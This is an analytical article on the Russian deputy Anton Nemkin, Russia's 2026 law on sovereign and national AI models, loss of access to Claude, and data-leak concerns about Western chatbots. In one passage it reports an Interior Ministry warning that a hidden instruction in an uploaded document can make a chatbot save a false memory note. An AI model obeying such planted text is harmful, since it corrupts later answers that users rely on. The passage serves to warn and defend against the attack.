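# Anton Nemkin on AI, Russian digital sovereignty and domestic models

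## Anton Nemkin and the Russian law on domestic AI models

Anton Igorevich Nemkin (born 1983) is a Russian politician from United Russia, the governing party, and a frequent commentator on technology in the Russian press. He argues that Russia should build and use its own artificial intelligence (AI) systems rather than depend on Western ones such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. He entered the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in October 2021 and sat on its committee for information policy, information technology and communications.

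Nemkin studied at the academy of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, and served in the FSB until 2014. In 2018 he founded Sochi Digital Valley, a fund with an estimated 250 million roubles of private investment. As a deputy he became federal coordinator of "Digital Russia", a United Russia project. The US Treasury sanctioned him on 24 March 2022, along with other Duma members, in response to the invasion of Ukraine. Britain and Canada sanctioned him too.

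Russia elected a new Duma in September 2026. Lenta.ru's *В Госдуме призвали не допустить потери контроля человека над ИИ* (2026) identifies Nemkin as a deputy and reports his comments on control over autonomous AI systems. It was published on 15 September, days before the vote, so it doesn't show whether he kept his seat. Nemkin is easy to confuse with two committee colleagues who share his first name, Anton Gorelkin and Anton Tkachev, because they comment on the same subjects and often make similar points.

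### Sovereignty and import substitution

The Russian debate involves both digital and technological sovereignty. Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to set and enforce its own rules over the networks, data and services used on its territory. Technological sovereignty is its ability to make and maintain critical technology without depending on foreign suppliers.

A country can have digital sovereignty over a foreign chatbot without having technological sovereignty. Under the Russian law on personal data, a company must first collect the data of Russian citizens in a database inside Russia, and must notify Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, of transfers abroad. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, by the lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), explains that the nationality of the database's owner does not matter. If an American company complied in full,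 Russia would have digital sovereignty over the chatbot because the company would be following Russian rules. Russia would still lack technological sovereignty, because the company could withdraw the model at any time and nobody in Russia could rebuild it.

Under sanctions, Russia has extended its policy of import substitution, which replaces foreign products with domestic ones. This can lead to technological sovereignty, but it may not. A ministry that replaces ChatGPT with a Russian assistant still depends indirectly on foreign technology if the assistant's developers started from a Chinese model that they could not have trained themselves.

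Two Russian products, GigaChat and YandexGPT, come up repeatedly as the replacements. GigaChat belongs to the state-controlled bank Sber, which launched it in 2023, and is the name of both a public chatbot and the family of models behind it. YandexGPT is the language model family of the Russian internet company Yandex, whose consumer assistant is now called Alisa AI.

### The March draft and the June retreat

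The first draft of the 2026 AI law was much broader than the law now in force. The digital ministry published it for public comment on 18 March, with a planned start date of 1 September 2027. It covered the development and use of AI in Russia, except in defence, state security and law enforcement. Its stated aims included technological sovereignty, according to the law firm KKMP's summary, *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). The draft would have required labels on AI-generated material and divided liability for unlawful results among developers, operators, service owners and users.

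The draft had three categories of favoured model. For both "sovereign" and "national" models, Russian citizens and companies had to carry out every stage of development and training in Russia, and the training data had to come from datasets that Russians had compiled there. KKMP found no concrete benefits attached to either status.

The third category, "trusted" models, mattered most in practice. State information systems and significant critical infrastructure belonging to state bodies and enterprises could use only models on a register of trusted ones. To enter the register, a model had to meet the security requirements of the FSB and of FSTEC, the agency for technical and export control. It also had to process data only inside Russia and meet quality standards for its sector. Sovereign and national models could join the register, but they did not qualify for use in state systems by origin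 alone.

A separate clause allowed Russian law to ban or restrict "cross-border" AI, meaning technology whose creation, use, transfer or destruction involved people or territory in two or more states. The draft did not ban any system by name, but almost any foreign chatbot fits this definition because its operator and user are in different countries.

In June, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told journalists at the St Petersburg economic forum that the government was not considering prohibitions, "including on foreign neural networks", and that the bill contained none. He said its purpose was to stimulate the development of Russian products and demand for them, and that the state sector and critical infrastructure should use Russian ones, according to *В России не будут запрещать иностранный ИИ, заявил Григоренко* (2026), a report from the state business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ).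 Two weeks later, the revised text did not require Russian language models in every information system, according to *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026), a report from the trade outlet CNews. Foreign products already used in sensitive areas could remain in use until 2032, provided their data stayed in Russia.

The presidential council on civil legislation had also objected that parts of the March text contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a note from another law firm, attributes the later cuts to that criticism. The drafters removed the cross-border clause and the provisions on trusted models, liability and copyright in AI-made works. The council's objections account well for the copyright changes, but the removal of the cross-border clause looks more like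 a result of the policy Grigorenko had announced.

### What Nemkin said about the bill

Nemkin spoke about the coming law on 9 June, the day after the report of Grigorenko's remarks. In the interview, summarised in ПРАЙМ's *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ могут рассмотреть до конца 2026 года* (2026), he said his main worry about neural networks was the lack of proper legal regulation. Russian law had no specialised terms for AI, which hampered everything from fighting abuse to designing state support. He listed abuses such as fraud, hacking and deepfakes, as well as unsettled questions about education, copyright and responsibility for content. He also raised the issue of the values that foreign models carry. He thought good domestic products existed, but that much of the market still used language models from abroad.

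A day later he added that the last thing Russia should want is to fall behind other countries in developing and understanding AI. He doubted that a ban on children's use of neural networks would work. He argued in РИА Новости's *В Госдуме призвали оберегать детей от влияния нейросетей* (2026) that the rules should reflect the principle that AI is a tool and the human role remains decisive.

These arguments support having a law, but they would fit almost any version of one. Nemkin does not discuss the conditions for sovereign and national models in either report, or where the state should require such models. He also greatly underestimated how quickly the Duma would act. On 9 June he expected it to start considering framework legislation before the end of the year, but it finished with the legislation in a month.

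The bill reached the Duma on 25 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*). Deputies passed it at first reading on 7 July (Парламентская газета, *Депутаты рассмотрят законопроект о поддержке развития искусственного интеллекта*, 2026) and at second and third readings the next day, thirteen days after its introduction (РАПСИ, *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ*, 2026). The upper house approved it on 17 July, and Кузнецов (2026) reported on 26 July, in *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России*, that President Vladimir Putin had signed it. It is now Federal Law No. 243-FZ (*Russia adopted its first AI law*, 2026).

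### The categories in the final act

The act has thirteen articles and leaves most of the detail to the government. It contains a general definition of AI, but its rules concern "large foundation models". According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), such a model is software that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level. It learns from datasets to recognise patterns, provide information, make decisions or predict outcomes, for objectives that a person has set. It must also serve as a basis for creating and refining other software, contain at least one billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and suit many different tasks.

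The threshold of one billion parameters is low, since Denuo says the models businesses now use have three billion or more. The requirement that a model be general excludes more systems, such as website recommendation systems. A model's country of origin does not matter at this stage. Thotahewage and Tarasenko list GigaChat and YandexGPT as examples of large foundation models, along with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese DeepSeek.

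Within this class the act separates sovereign from national models, which the March draft had treated alike.

| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's work | A Russian company develops the model and controls its characteristics at every stage of its life | A Russian company sets and changes the "essential characteristics", from a list that the government will draw up |
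| Foreign components | None | Permissible under an open-source licence, including other large foundation models |
| Repeatability | The developer can reproduce the whole development cycle, including training | No such condition |

Repeatability is the strictest of these. According to Denuo, it extends to the "matrix of initial coefficients", which seems to mean the values from which training starts. A company that takes a published foreign model and trains it further cannot repeat the work that produced the original, so its product can be national but not sovereign. Denuo names the Chinese families Qwen and DeepSeek as open models that Russian businesses already build on.

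*Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (Гончарук, 2026), an article in the government newspaper, explains the distinction more simply: sovereign models use only domestic components, while national models may also use open foreign ones. Tkachev, the committee's first deputy chairman, explained it in much the same way on 11 July in Вести.ru's *Депутат* (2026). He considered the national category a good balance because it let Russia use the best foreign work and still keep its data secure. Commentators were already matching companies to categories in June, when Antipov (2026), in *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»*, put Sber in the sovereign category and Yandex in the national one.

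Models in both categories must process requests and store data in data centres located in Russia and owned by Russian companies. The personal data law, by contrast, does not restrict who owns the data centres. The models must also pass a check that they comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure the government has yet to issue. None of the law firms' summaries lists a condition on the origin of the chips.

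The developer must be controlled by the Russian Federation, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no second nationality, and control means more than 50% of the votes. Denuo notes that this allows joint ventures with a foreign minority partner. Thotahewage and Tarasenko describe the threshold as 50% or more of the capital, which would allow an even split. Pepeliaev Group and Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a law firm's note to business, both give the threshold as more than 50%.

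Developers who qualify can receive state support and access state data for training. They may also train on copyrighted works without infringement if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without technical barriers. In return, they must secure the model, write rules for its operation and retirement, and keep technical documentation that lets others judge its safety.

### Where Russian models become compulsory

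The act gives the government the power to define cases in which only sovereign or national models are permissible, but does not itself order any ministry, hospital or bank to change models. The official reasoning refers to "sensitive" areas such as government information systems, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list of cases could be longer. On 2 September, Grigorenko treated the question of where such models may or must operate as unsettled, and mentioned education and state administration among the sectors that matter to the state (Белкин, *В законе об ИИ представлены определения национальной современной модели*, 2026).

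The transition period reported in June remains, with conditions. Until 1 September 2032, the compulsory-use rule will not apply to information systems built with large foundation models that existed or were in operation on 1 March 2027, as long as data processing and storage stay in Russia. An agency that runs a foreign model on servers in Moscow could therefore have five and a half years to replace it, but one that sends its queries to servers in California would not qualify for the exemption.

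Only part of the act took effect on 1 September 2026. The definitions of AI and of large foundation models came into force that day, along with the powers of the president, the government and federal agencies, according to ПРАЙМ's *В России с 1 сентября вступили в силу положения о регулировании ИИ* (2026). Pepeliaev Group dates the sovereign and national categories, the developers' duties and the labelling rules to 1 March 2027, so on its timetable no model can hold either status before then. The accounts conflict over when the government's powers begin. Thotahewage and Tarasenko place them in March 2027 too, including the power to make Russian models compulsory. The cut-off date in the transition rule fits their reading, at least for the power to make Russian models compulsory.

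### What remains open to private users and firms

The act does not stop private individuals or companies from using ChatGPT or any other foreign model. It also rules out restrictions on international cooperation in AI, as ПРАЙМ notes, which makes it very different from the cross-border clause of March. Labels on AI-generated sound and images are voluntary, and platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day only have to give people a way to add them.

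The constraints on firms come mostly from elsewhere. An employee who pastes a customer's details into a foreign chatbot may be making a cross-border transfer of personal data, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko advise against putting personal data into any AI system. A company in a regulated industry also has to take the government's unwritten list into account. Firm.One sees a risk to competition there, since state support and reserved markets could help a few developers become dominant and expose them to antitrust claims.

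Firm.One lists the ministry's March draft among the federal bills still in progress, so the provisions on trusted models and the cross-border clause could return in a separate law. Another draft would class the development, introduction and circulation of AI as strategic activities under the rules on foreign investment. Firm.One warns that under the draft's July wording, companies that only use AI components in their products could need official approval for deals with foreign investors.

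## Dependence on foreign AI: control, sanctions and loss of access

The 2026 law leaves private Russians free to use foreign chatbots, but it cannot make foreign companies serve them. Nemkin objects to relying on those companies mainly because Russia has no control over them. Other Russian politicians are more concerned that the companies will leave.

### The argument from control

Nemkin made his case to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on 15 September 2026, shortly after Western AI executives called for a slower race between models. Lenta.ru noted in its report of his remarks that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed that the risk of human extinction from AI was serious.

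He was discussing AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. He described agents that can set their own tasks, use outside services and work with code, files and digital infrastructure. If a chatbot makes a mistake, he said, the user can simply close the window, but the consequences of an error are completely different once an autonomous agent has access to real systems. Салов (2026) quotes the comparison in *Россия сказала свое слово в споре с нейросетями*.

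The argument he built on this has four steps:

1. AI progress will continue anyway, because if some countries give up developing AI, others will not.
2. The task is therefore to manage AI and not to stop it or slow it artificially. Managing it means understanding what systems can and cannot do, assigning responsibility and keeping people in control.
3. A state cannot control the risks if critical technologies, computing power and key decisions lie outside its jurisdiction.
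4. Russia therefore needs its own models, infrastructure and specialists, though this does not exclude international cooperation.

The first step implies that a country which stops will fall behind, which Nemkin had already warned against in June. The cooperation he meant was the exchange of scientific and technological expertise, according to REGIONS.RU's *ИИ может выйти из-под контроля* (2026). He also wanted Russian rules to keep up with new models and agents without excessively limiting useful ones.

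### Could countries agree to slow down?

Two days before Nemkin dismissed the idea of slowing AI development, Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, said a slowdown would not work, despite industry leaders' appeals for one (RT's *Дмитриев назвал невозможным замедление развития ИИ*, 2026).

They are right about a country that stops alone, but a joint slowdown is a different proposal. Two Russian academics think international agreement would be difficult, which is a weaker claim than Nemkin's. Sergei Kuznetsov, head of the department of data analysis and AI at the Higher School of Economics, said in October that the threats were real but that effective international control would be extremely hard to arrange (RT's *Аналитик Кузнецов: угрозы развития ИИ реальны*, 2026). Timur Sadykov, who runs an AI laboratory at Plekhanov University, thought countries had to negotiate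 "in any case". But he doubted that Russia's partners could reach agreements and keep them, and concluded that technological sovereignty was the only right course (Говорит Москва's *Эксперт призвал стремиться к технологическому суверенитету России*, 2026).

The remaining objections to the argument are analysis and don't come from a named critic. One is that few countries would need to agree to a slowdown. In *Технологии искусственного интеллекта как основа обеспечения технологического суверенитета* (2026), Konstantin Pantserev of St Petersburg State University counts 69 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. On those figures, a deal between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the leading work whether or not Russia joined. That makes a slowdown easier to coordinate than Nemkin implies, but leaves Russia with little say in whether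 one happens. Someone who favoured a slowdown could still want Russia to build its own models in case the talks failed.

Nemkin also treats managing AI and slowing it down as alternatives, but slowing it down could be one way to manage it. Regulators need time to learn what a new agent can do and to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. If new models arrive faster than regulators can write rules for them, delaying their release would help with the tasks he lists.

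### What jurisdiction gives a state

A state with jurisdiction over a developer can give it orders, inspect it and punish it. The United States used this power on 12 June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the newest models from the American company Anthropic. The order required Anthropic to immediately deny access to foreign nationals inside and outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

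The US government could shut off two leading models worldwide within a day because their developer was an American company. The Russian government could only have blocked Claude inside Russia, and to that extent Nemkin is right about jurisdiction.

Technical control, by contrast, means being able to predict what a system will do, limit what it can access and stop it in time. A Russian court could order Sber to withdraw an agent, but the order would not help Sber's engineers foresee that the agent was about to delete the wrong database. President Putin said in November that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its domestic foundation models (RT's *Путин: Россия должна сама контролировать безопасность отечественных ИИ-моделей*, 2026). This aim is sensible, and it implies that Russians do not control a model merely because they built it.

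Whoever runs an agent has much of the technical control over it. If a Russian hospital runs a foreign open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) on its own servers, the hospital decides which records the agent can open, whether a doctor must approve each change and when to switch the agent off. The hospital, its staff and its servers are all under Russian jurisdiction, although the developer is not.

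The hospital would still know little about how the developer trained the model, and might miss a fault or hidden behaviour that came from the training. It would have even less control over a chatbot on the developer's servers, because the developer could change or withdraw it. Nemkin's third step is therefore stronger for services hosted abroad than for models that Russians run themselves. The claim that a state *cannot* control the risks of foreign technology is too strong.

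Nemkin's contrast between chatbots and agents applies equally to Russian and foreign models. A Russian agent with permission to move money can do as much damage as an American one. The contrast is a good argument for limiting permissions, keeping logs and requiring a person to approve serious actions. But it also makes chatbots sound safer than they are, since closing the window does not undo bad advice the user has already followed.

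Domestic models also do little to stop agents run from abroad. An attacker in another country could direct an agent at a Russian bank over the internet even if the bank's own staff used GigaChat. Говорит Москва followed Sadykov's remarks with a warning from the intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that AI models would be capable of destructive cyberattacks on governments and businesses within a few years. Of the things Nemkin asks for, specialists would probably help most, because someone has to secure the systems under attack. Russian models could help these specialists if foreign suppliers refused to.

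### Nemkin on the return of Western companies

On 20 August 2025, Nemkin told the state news agency TASS that talk of Western IT companies returning to Russia was premature and worried the domestic IT business. He said Russia no longer depended on foreign solutions and had built its own cloud services, corporate software and applications, so the return of Western corporations was "secondary" (TASS's *Russian lawmaker says it's early to talk about return*).

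He supported this with several figures, for which TASS gives no source. Almost 73% of Russian companies were taking part in import substitution, and companies' use of domestic software was more than double its level before the sanctions. More than half of the technologies in Russian companies were Russian products, and the companies had developed another quarter themselves.

The 73% figure is weak evidence of independence because it counts every company that has started replacing foreign technology, however little it has replaced. It could include a firm that has changed its email program but still runs a foreign database. The figures also cover business technology in general rather than AI models. In June 2026 Nemkin himself thought that much of the Russian market still used language models developed abroad, so even if he was right about other software, dependence on foreign AI had not ended.

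Speaking about AI on 8 July 2026, Sergei Boyarsky, the chairman of Nemkin's committee, said that Western products could stop complying with Russian law or "slam the door", and that Russia had already become hooked on them once. He wanted as many citizens, organisations and state bodies as possible to use Russian models, and credited Sber and Yandex with developing them (Теляшев, *Депутат: России нужно пользоваться собственными моделями ИИ*, 2026). In the TASS interview, Nemkin did not make the similar argument that Western companies might come back and then leave again.

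Nemkin does not appear to have commented publicly on OpenAI's restrictions on Russian users or on the wave of Claude account closures that followed in the autumn. Those closures are still a good test of Boyarsky's argument and of how far it supports Nemkin's conclusion.

### How Russian users lost access to Claude

Anthropic does not officially offer Claude in Russia. Its consumer terms and its *Commercial Terms* for businesses both permit use only in line with its policy on supported countries and regions. In September 2025 RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* listed Russia, along with China, North Korea and Iran, among the countries whose companies already could not use Anthropic's commercial services.

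That month the company extended the ban to organisations more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operated. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives security as the main reason: authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or work with intelligence services, and such companies could use Claude for military purposes or to improve competing models. The announcement names China several times and does not mention Russia.

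Many Russians used Claude anyway, often through a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location. Ivan Kopylov, a technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI, said on 22 October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited access from Russia but did not always enforce the rule carefully. He thought the companies might block Russians completely after listing on a stock exchange (Верпета, *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude*, 2026).

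By then enforcement was getting stricter. Anthropic had reportedly closed several hundred Russian accounts in May, and some IT workers and entrepreneurs lost work correspondence and projects. Users began reporting another wave of closures on 1 October. They included Roman Maresov, the head of e-commerce at Yandex, which makes one of the models meant to replace Western ones. Another user had paid $200 a month for more than a year and connected through a server in Helsinki. Users in Hong Kong, which Anthropic also does not support, reported closures too, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026).

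At the end of October, users reported that they now had to verify their identity before they could use Claude. They had to name the country that issued their passport, upload a photograph of the passport and take a selfie while turning their head (Балакирев, *Нейросеть Claude начала блокировать аккаунты россиян после верификации*, 2026). Those who uploaded a Russian passport said that Anthropic closed their accounts immediately.

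Some Russians who lost access to Claude did not live in Russia. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic offers Claude there, and he paid for it and used it for work. The company closed his account two days after charging him. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems. One received a letter saying that automated systems had found many signals of a usage policy breach and that staff had confirmed the finding, but it did not specify the breach.

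The published terms only partly explain these cases. A person in Moscow who reached Claude through a VPN broke the condition on supported regions. The man in New Zealand was in a supported country, and Meduza found nothing about nationality or citizenship in the regional policy. The 50% ownership rule applies only to organisations. Some Chinese citizens passed the same check, which is evidence against a blanket ban on passports from unsupported countries. Anthropic said that verification was for security and compliance, but had not confirmed that nationality caused the closures (Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans*, 2026).

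From 12 November, Russian companies could not use Claude, wherever their staff were located, according to Москва 24's *Нейросеть Claude не будет доступна для россиян с 12 ноября* (2026).

On 30 November several outlets, including Ведомости, reported that the restrictions might have reached 90% of Russian users (*Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями*, 2026). The estimate came from MWS AI, which based it on information from AI companies, social media posts and a survey of paying users. It covers only people inside Russia and includes both those whom Claude asked for identification and those who lost their accounts. Fewer than 5% of those asked to verify their identity succeeded, Kopylov said (Аль-Юсифи, *До 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с блокировкой аккаунтов*, 2026). MWS AI works in the same market and has an interest in the subject,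 and its figure is an informed guess, but it is consistent with the many individual reports.

These events support Boyarsky's warning. Russians had built their work around a service they could use only because the supplier did not enforce its own rules, and they had little recourse when it began to. Blocked users could appeal and, in many cases, export their data, but appeals rarely succeed. The Moscow Times reports that Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts worldwide in the first half of 2026, received about 398,000 appeals and restored 42,000 accounts.

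However, the losses fell on individuals and private firms, and no reports describe a Russian ministry or power station failing because it lost Claude. The harm from a cut-off depends on how much an organisation relies on the service and how quickly it can switch. The order behind the June suspension also interrupted access for Americans, so the risk is not limited to Russia.

### Domestic models or more foreign suppliers

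The risk of losing access to foreign AI is a reason for a company to have an alternative, but not necessarily a Russian one. The company can use a domestic model, which no foreign government can switch off, or it can use several foreign suppliers and keep its software easy to move between them if one withdraws.

The second remedy works only if the suppliers are unlikely to withdraw together. Three American companies would offer little protection because one decision in Washington could affect them all. An American and a Chinese company would offer more. Russian businesses seem to be considering Chinese suppliers for this reason. Alexander Danilov, the head of the software company Nodul, told TASS in November that their interest in Chinese models had grown, as Аль-Юсифи reports. Turning to Chinese models is an obvious response to losing Claude, and it does not require a Russian model.

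Nemkin favours domestic models as the remedy for dependence on foreign AI. He told RT that Russia needed its own, and he allowed for cooperation through an exchange of expertise, which is different from buying AI from several countries. In 2025 he welcomed competition between Russian companies as the next stage of the market and regarded the return of Western companies as secondary.

The risk of losing access does not justify that preference on its own. Nemkin also needs the jurisdiction argument, because a Chinese developer is as far outside Russian jurisdiction as an American one. Together, the two arguments make a reasonable case for using a domestic model in a ministry or a power grid, where a foreign supplier's decision could do serious harm. An ordinary firm that uses AI to write code or translate letters may need only a second foreign supplier.

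Pantserev also worries about dependence, arguing that the United States can make access to its technology conditional on a country's policies, but he proposes a different remedy. He considers Russian AI research too piecemeal, because training models from scratch is so expensive, and suggests that technology companies across the Eurasian Economic Union, which also includes Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, develop AI together. Russia would have full jurisdiction over only part of such a project, but it would share the cost with its partners, who would gain an alternative to the American Llama models that Kazakh and Kyrgyz developers have used to build their own.

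## Data leaks and foreign values in Western chatbots

Even if a foreign chatbot never closes its Russian users' accounts, it receives everything they type, and its answers may reflect its developers' assumptions. Russian officials have cited both as reasons to limit foreign models. The two concerns are independent, because a chatbot could protect users' data and still give slanted answers.

Nemkin raised the question of values in his interview of 9 June 2026. The published accounts of his AI interviews that June and September concentrate on regulation, children and autonomous agents. The detailed warnings about data come from government bodies, not Nemkin, though he comments on technology so often that he may have said something similar elsewhere.

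### How a prompt can expose information

A chatbot's servers need the readable text of a prompt to answer it, so encryption protects the text from eavesdroppers in transit but not from the company that runs the service. The company normally keeps the conversation so that the user can return to it, and its staff may be able to read it. ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek also collect user data for training by default, according to *DeepSeek*, a privacy guide from the Russian security company Kaspersky.

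Training creates a different risk from storage. The developer uses the text to adjust the model's parameters, and models sometimes memorise unusual strings, such as a phone number or a passage of code, well enough to reproduce them for somebody else. This is unlikely to happen to any one prompt, but developers have no reliable way to remove a single document from a trained model.

Many chatbots also have a memory, which saves facts about the user and adds them to later conversations, so she doesn't have to repeat that she is diabetic or looking for a new job. But anyone who gets into the account can quickly read what she revealed over a year. Criminals can get this data by stealing her password or breaking into the company's systems, and a government can order the company to hand it over.

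Russian employees send sensitive material to chatbots. Solar, a Russian security company, analysed traffic from 150 client organisations and found that they sent 30 times as much data to public AI services in 2025 as in 2024. The data included presentations, strategy papers, financial reports, customer databases and source code, and 46% of the confidential files and prompts went through ChatGPT, as www1.ru (2026) reported. Solar's clients are not a random sample of Russian companies, and the 30-fold rise is probably due in large part to a low starting point. The figures also don't measure how much of the material outsiders obtained, if any.

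The best argument for treating this as a national problem is that foreign governments could obtain the data. An American company must obey American courts and agencies, and Russia is in open conflict with the United States over Ukraine. A profile of a defence engineer's debts, illnesses and worries would help an intelligence service that wanted to recruit him, and Russian regulators could do little about it. The digital ministry's March 2026 draft would have covered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because they transfer users' queries and dialogues out of the country, according to the state news agency RIA, as relayed by United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet.

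### The Interior Ministry on ChatGPT's memory

On 8 November 2026 the Interior Ministry's department for computer crime warned that ChatGPT's memory could build a "digital dossier" on a user's work, health, income and private feelings. The warning relied on the study *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. By the ministry's account, ChatGPT created almost 96% of the memory entries in the study on its own, and 91% of those contained personal data, such as real names, addresses and social or economic status. Half of the cases included information about health or personal beliefs, according to Коммерсантъ's *В МВД предупредили о рисках для данных при использовании ChatGPT* (2026).

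The ministry added that a pseudonym does not guarantee anonymity, because a person's job, town and illness may together be enough to identify them. It also described how an attacker can corrupt a chatbot's memory by hiding an instruction in a document. When a user uploads the document, the chatbot treats the hidden text as a request and saves a false note. Its later answers rely on that note, which could be especially harmful in professional or official work.

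Industry experts replied that all search platforms and services build such profiles to improve their results, according to BFM.ru's *МВД предупредило, что ChatGPT собирает цифровое досье на своих пользователей* (2026). The dossier could still do harm, because people often tell a chatbot why they want to know something, which a search query rarely reveals. But the experts' point weakens the warning as an argument for domestic AI, because Yandex runs Russia's largest search engine and so, by their account, builds such profiles too.

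Коммерсантъ reports that the ministry advises checking the memory settings, keeping official and confidential documents out of ChatGPT, removing identifying details from prompts and using temporary chats. These steps don't involve switching to a Russian chatbot, and they would also be sensible for people who use one.

### The Western restrictions on DeepSeek

In early 2025, New York, Texas, Virginia and other American states reached a similar conclusion about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. They banned it from government employees' devices because it could pass user data to the Chinese government, according to the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol on the tightening of control over foreign AI systems*. Chernovol, who works at the Moscow economic research institute, sees the bans as part of a general trend towards protecting national sovereignty and expects them to spread to more of the market.

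In February 2025 a Democrat and a Republican in the US House of Representatives proposed a similar ban for federal devices. According to Nover's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon*, it would have worked much like the 2022 ban on TikTok. Lithuania's data protection authority told residents to think carefully before entering sensitive data into DeepSeek (VDAI's *The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app*). Italy's authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

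These measures support the Russian argument about data, because the governments that took them accepted that the developer's country matters. Russia had already acted on official use by then. On 31 July 2023 its regulator FSTEC recommended banning civil servants from using AI such as ChatGPT at work, according to *Безопасный ИИ в Республике Татарстан*, a presentation on AI safety in the region of Tatarstan.

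The American bans were narrow, however. They barred one Chinese product, DeepSeek, from government equipment but left citizens free to use it at home, and they did not require officials to use an American model instead. They are a good precedent for keeping ChatGPT out of a Russian ministry, but a much weaker one for steering the whole population towards GigaChat.

Whether Western and Chinese services are comparable is also disputed. Proton's *Is deepseek safe*, from a Swiss company that sells privacy software, accepts that the United States and the European Union can demand data from technology companies too. But it argues that Western companies can challenge those demands in court, while DeepSeek has no legal means to resist Beijing. The difference is real but matters less to a Russian user, who cannot make OpenAI go to court on his behalf. Supporters of domestic AI also face the awkward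 question of whether Sber, which the Russian state controls, could refuse a demand from the FSB.

### Whether a Russian service removes the risk

Moving from ChatGPT to GigaChat changes who holds the data. It does less about the other ways in which data can escape.

| Risk | With a Russian chatbot | With a model on the organisation's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Storage by an outside company | Moves to a Russian company | Ends |
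| Use of prompts in training | Depends on the Russian company's policy | The organisation decides |
| Personal profile in memory | Remains if the service has a memory | The organisation decides |
| Theft by criminals | Remains | Remains, and depends on the organisation's own security |
| Demands by a foreign state | Become much harder to enforce | Become much harder to enforce |
| Demands by the Russian state | Become easier to enforce | Remain possible |

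In March 2025 the Institute of Internal Auditors, a Russian professional association, asked 211 Russian auditors about the main risks of using public AI for work, and 73% chose leaks of confidential data. The question's examples of public AI included the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT as well as ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

Storing data in Russia would not fully protect it either. American law can require an American company to hand over data from servers it controls abroad, so US authorities could still demand data from a ChatGPT server in Moscow. For data security, who owns and controls the servers matters more than where the model was trained. A Russian firm that ran DeepSeek's published model on its own machines would be better protected, even though the model is Chinese, because it would not need to send prompts outside the firm.

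Whether the last change in the table is good or bad depends on the user. The defence engineer has most to fear from a foreign intelligence service and should prefer a Russian system. A journalist investigating corruption in Moscow has more to fear from the Russian state, so a foreign service may well be safer for her.

Nemkin has answered a similar concern about a messenger. From 1 September 2025 the authorities required sellers to pre-install Max, the new national messenger, on phones sold in Russia. Two days later he told state media that the rumour that Max would use AI to "write denunciations" of its users was "pure science fiction", with no technical capabilities or legal grounds for it. He added that most people's phones had long carried apps from Sber, the bank VTB and the state services portal, and that there had not been "a single case" of built-in AI informing on users or tracking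 their personal actions. He thought people spread such rumours to undermine trust in domestic digital products, according to Meduza's *Russian lawmaker says new mandatory messenger app will not use AI*.

His denial may be correct, but it covers only reporting by the app itself. The 2016 Yarovaya law requires messaging services in Russia to store users' messages and give them to the security services on request, so investigators can get messages without the app reporting anyone. The absence of known cases is also weak evidence, because the public would not normally learn of such requests. OpenAI could also say that its main purpose is to help users, not to watch them. If that would not reassure Nemkin, his assurance about Max should not settle the matter for Russians who distrust the state.

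Some people in the Russian software industry are also concerned. Natalya Kasperskaya, board chair of an association of domestic software developers, has called for a ban on digital ratings of citizens and for a right to refuse digitalisation. According to the Communist Party's Moscow newspaper, she argues that data analysis systems which work well inside companies should not operate across the whole country, because that would create a threat of total surveillance (КПРФ, 2025). The association's members sell Russian software, so she has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

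The rules on stored data may also come to cover chatbots. Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol warned of the risk of rising costs for AI services* discusses a proposal that could require AI services with more than 500,000 daily users to keep user data in Russia. The proposal defines a message as any information a user sends or receives, and Chernovol asks whether this includes every request to an AI system. He expects some foreign services to stay out of Russia if the proposal passes, and thinks Roskomnadzor may block others that do not comply.

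### How a model acquires values

Developers shape a model's answers at several stages. They first train it to predict text, so it picks up the assumptions common in that text. If most of its training text about marriage or patriotism comes from American websites, it is likely to default to American assumptions, even when it answers in Russian.

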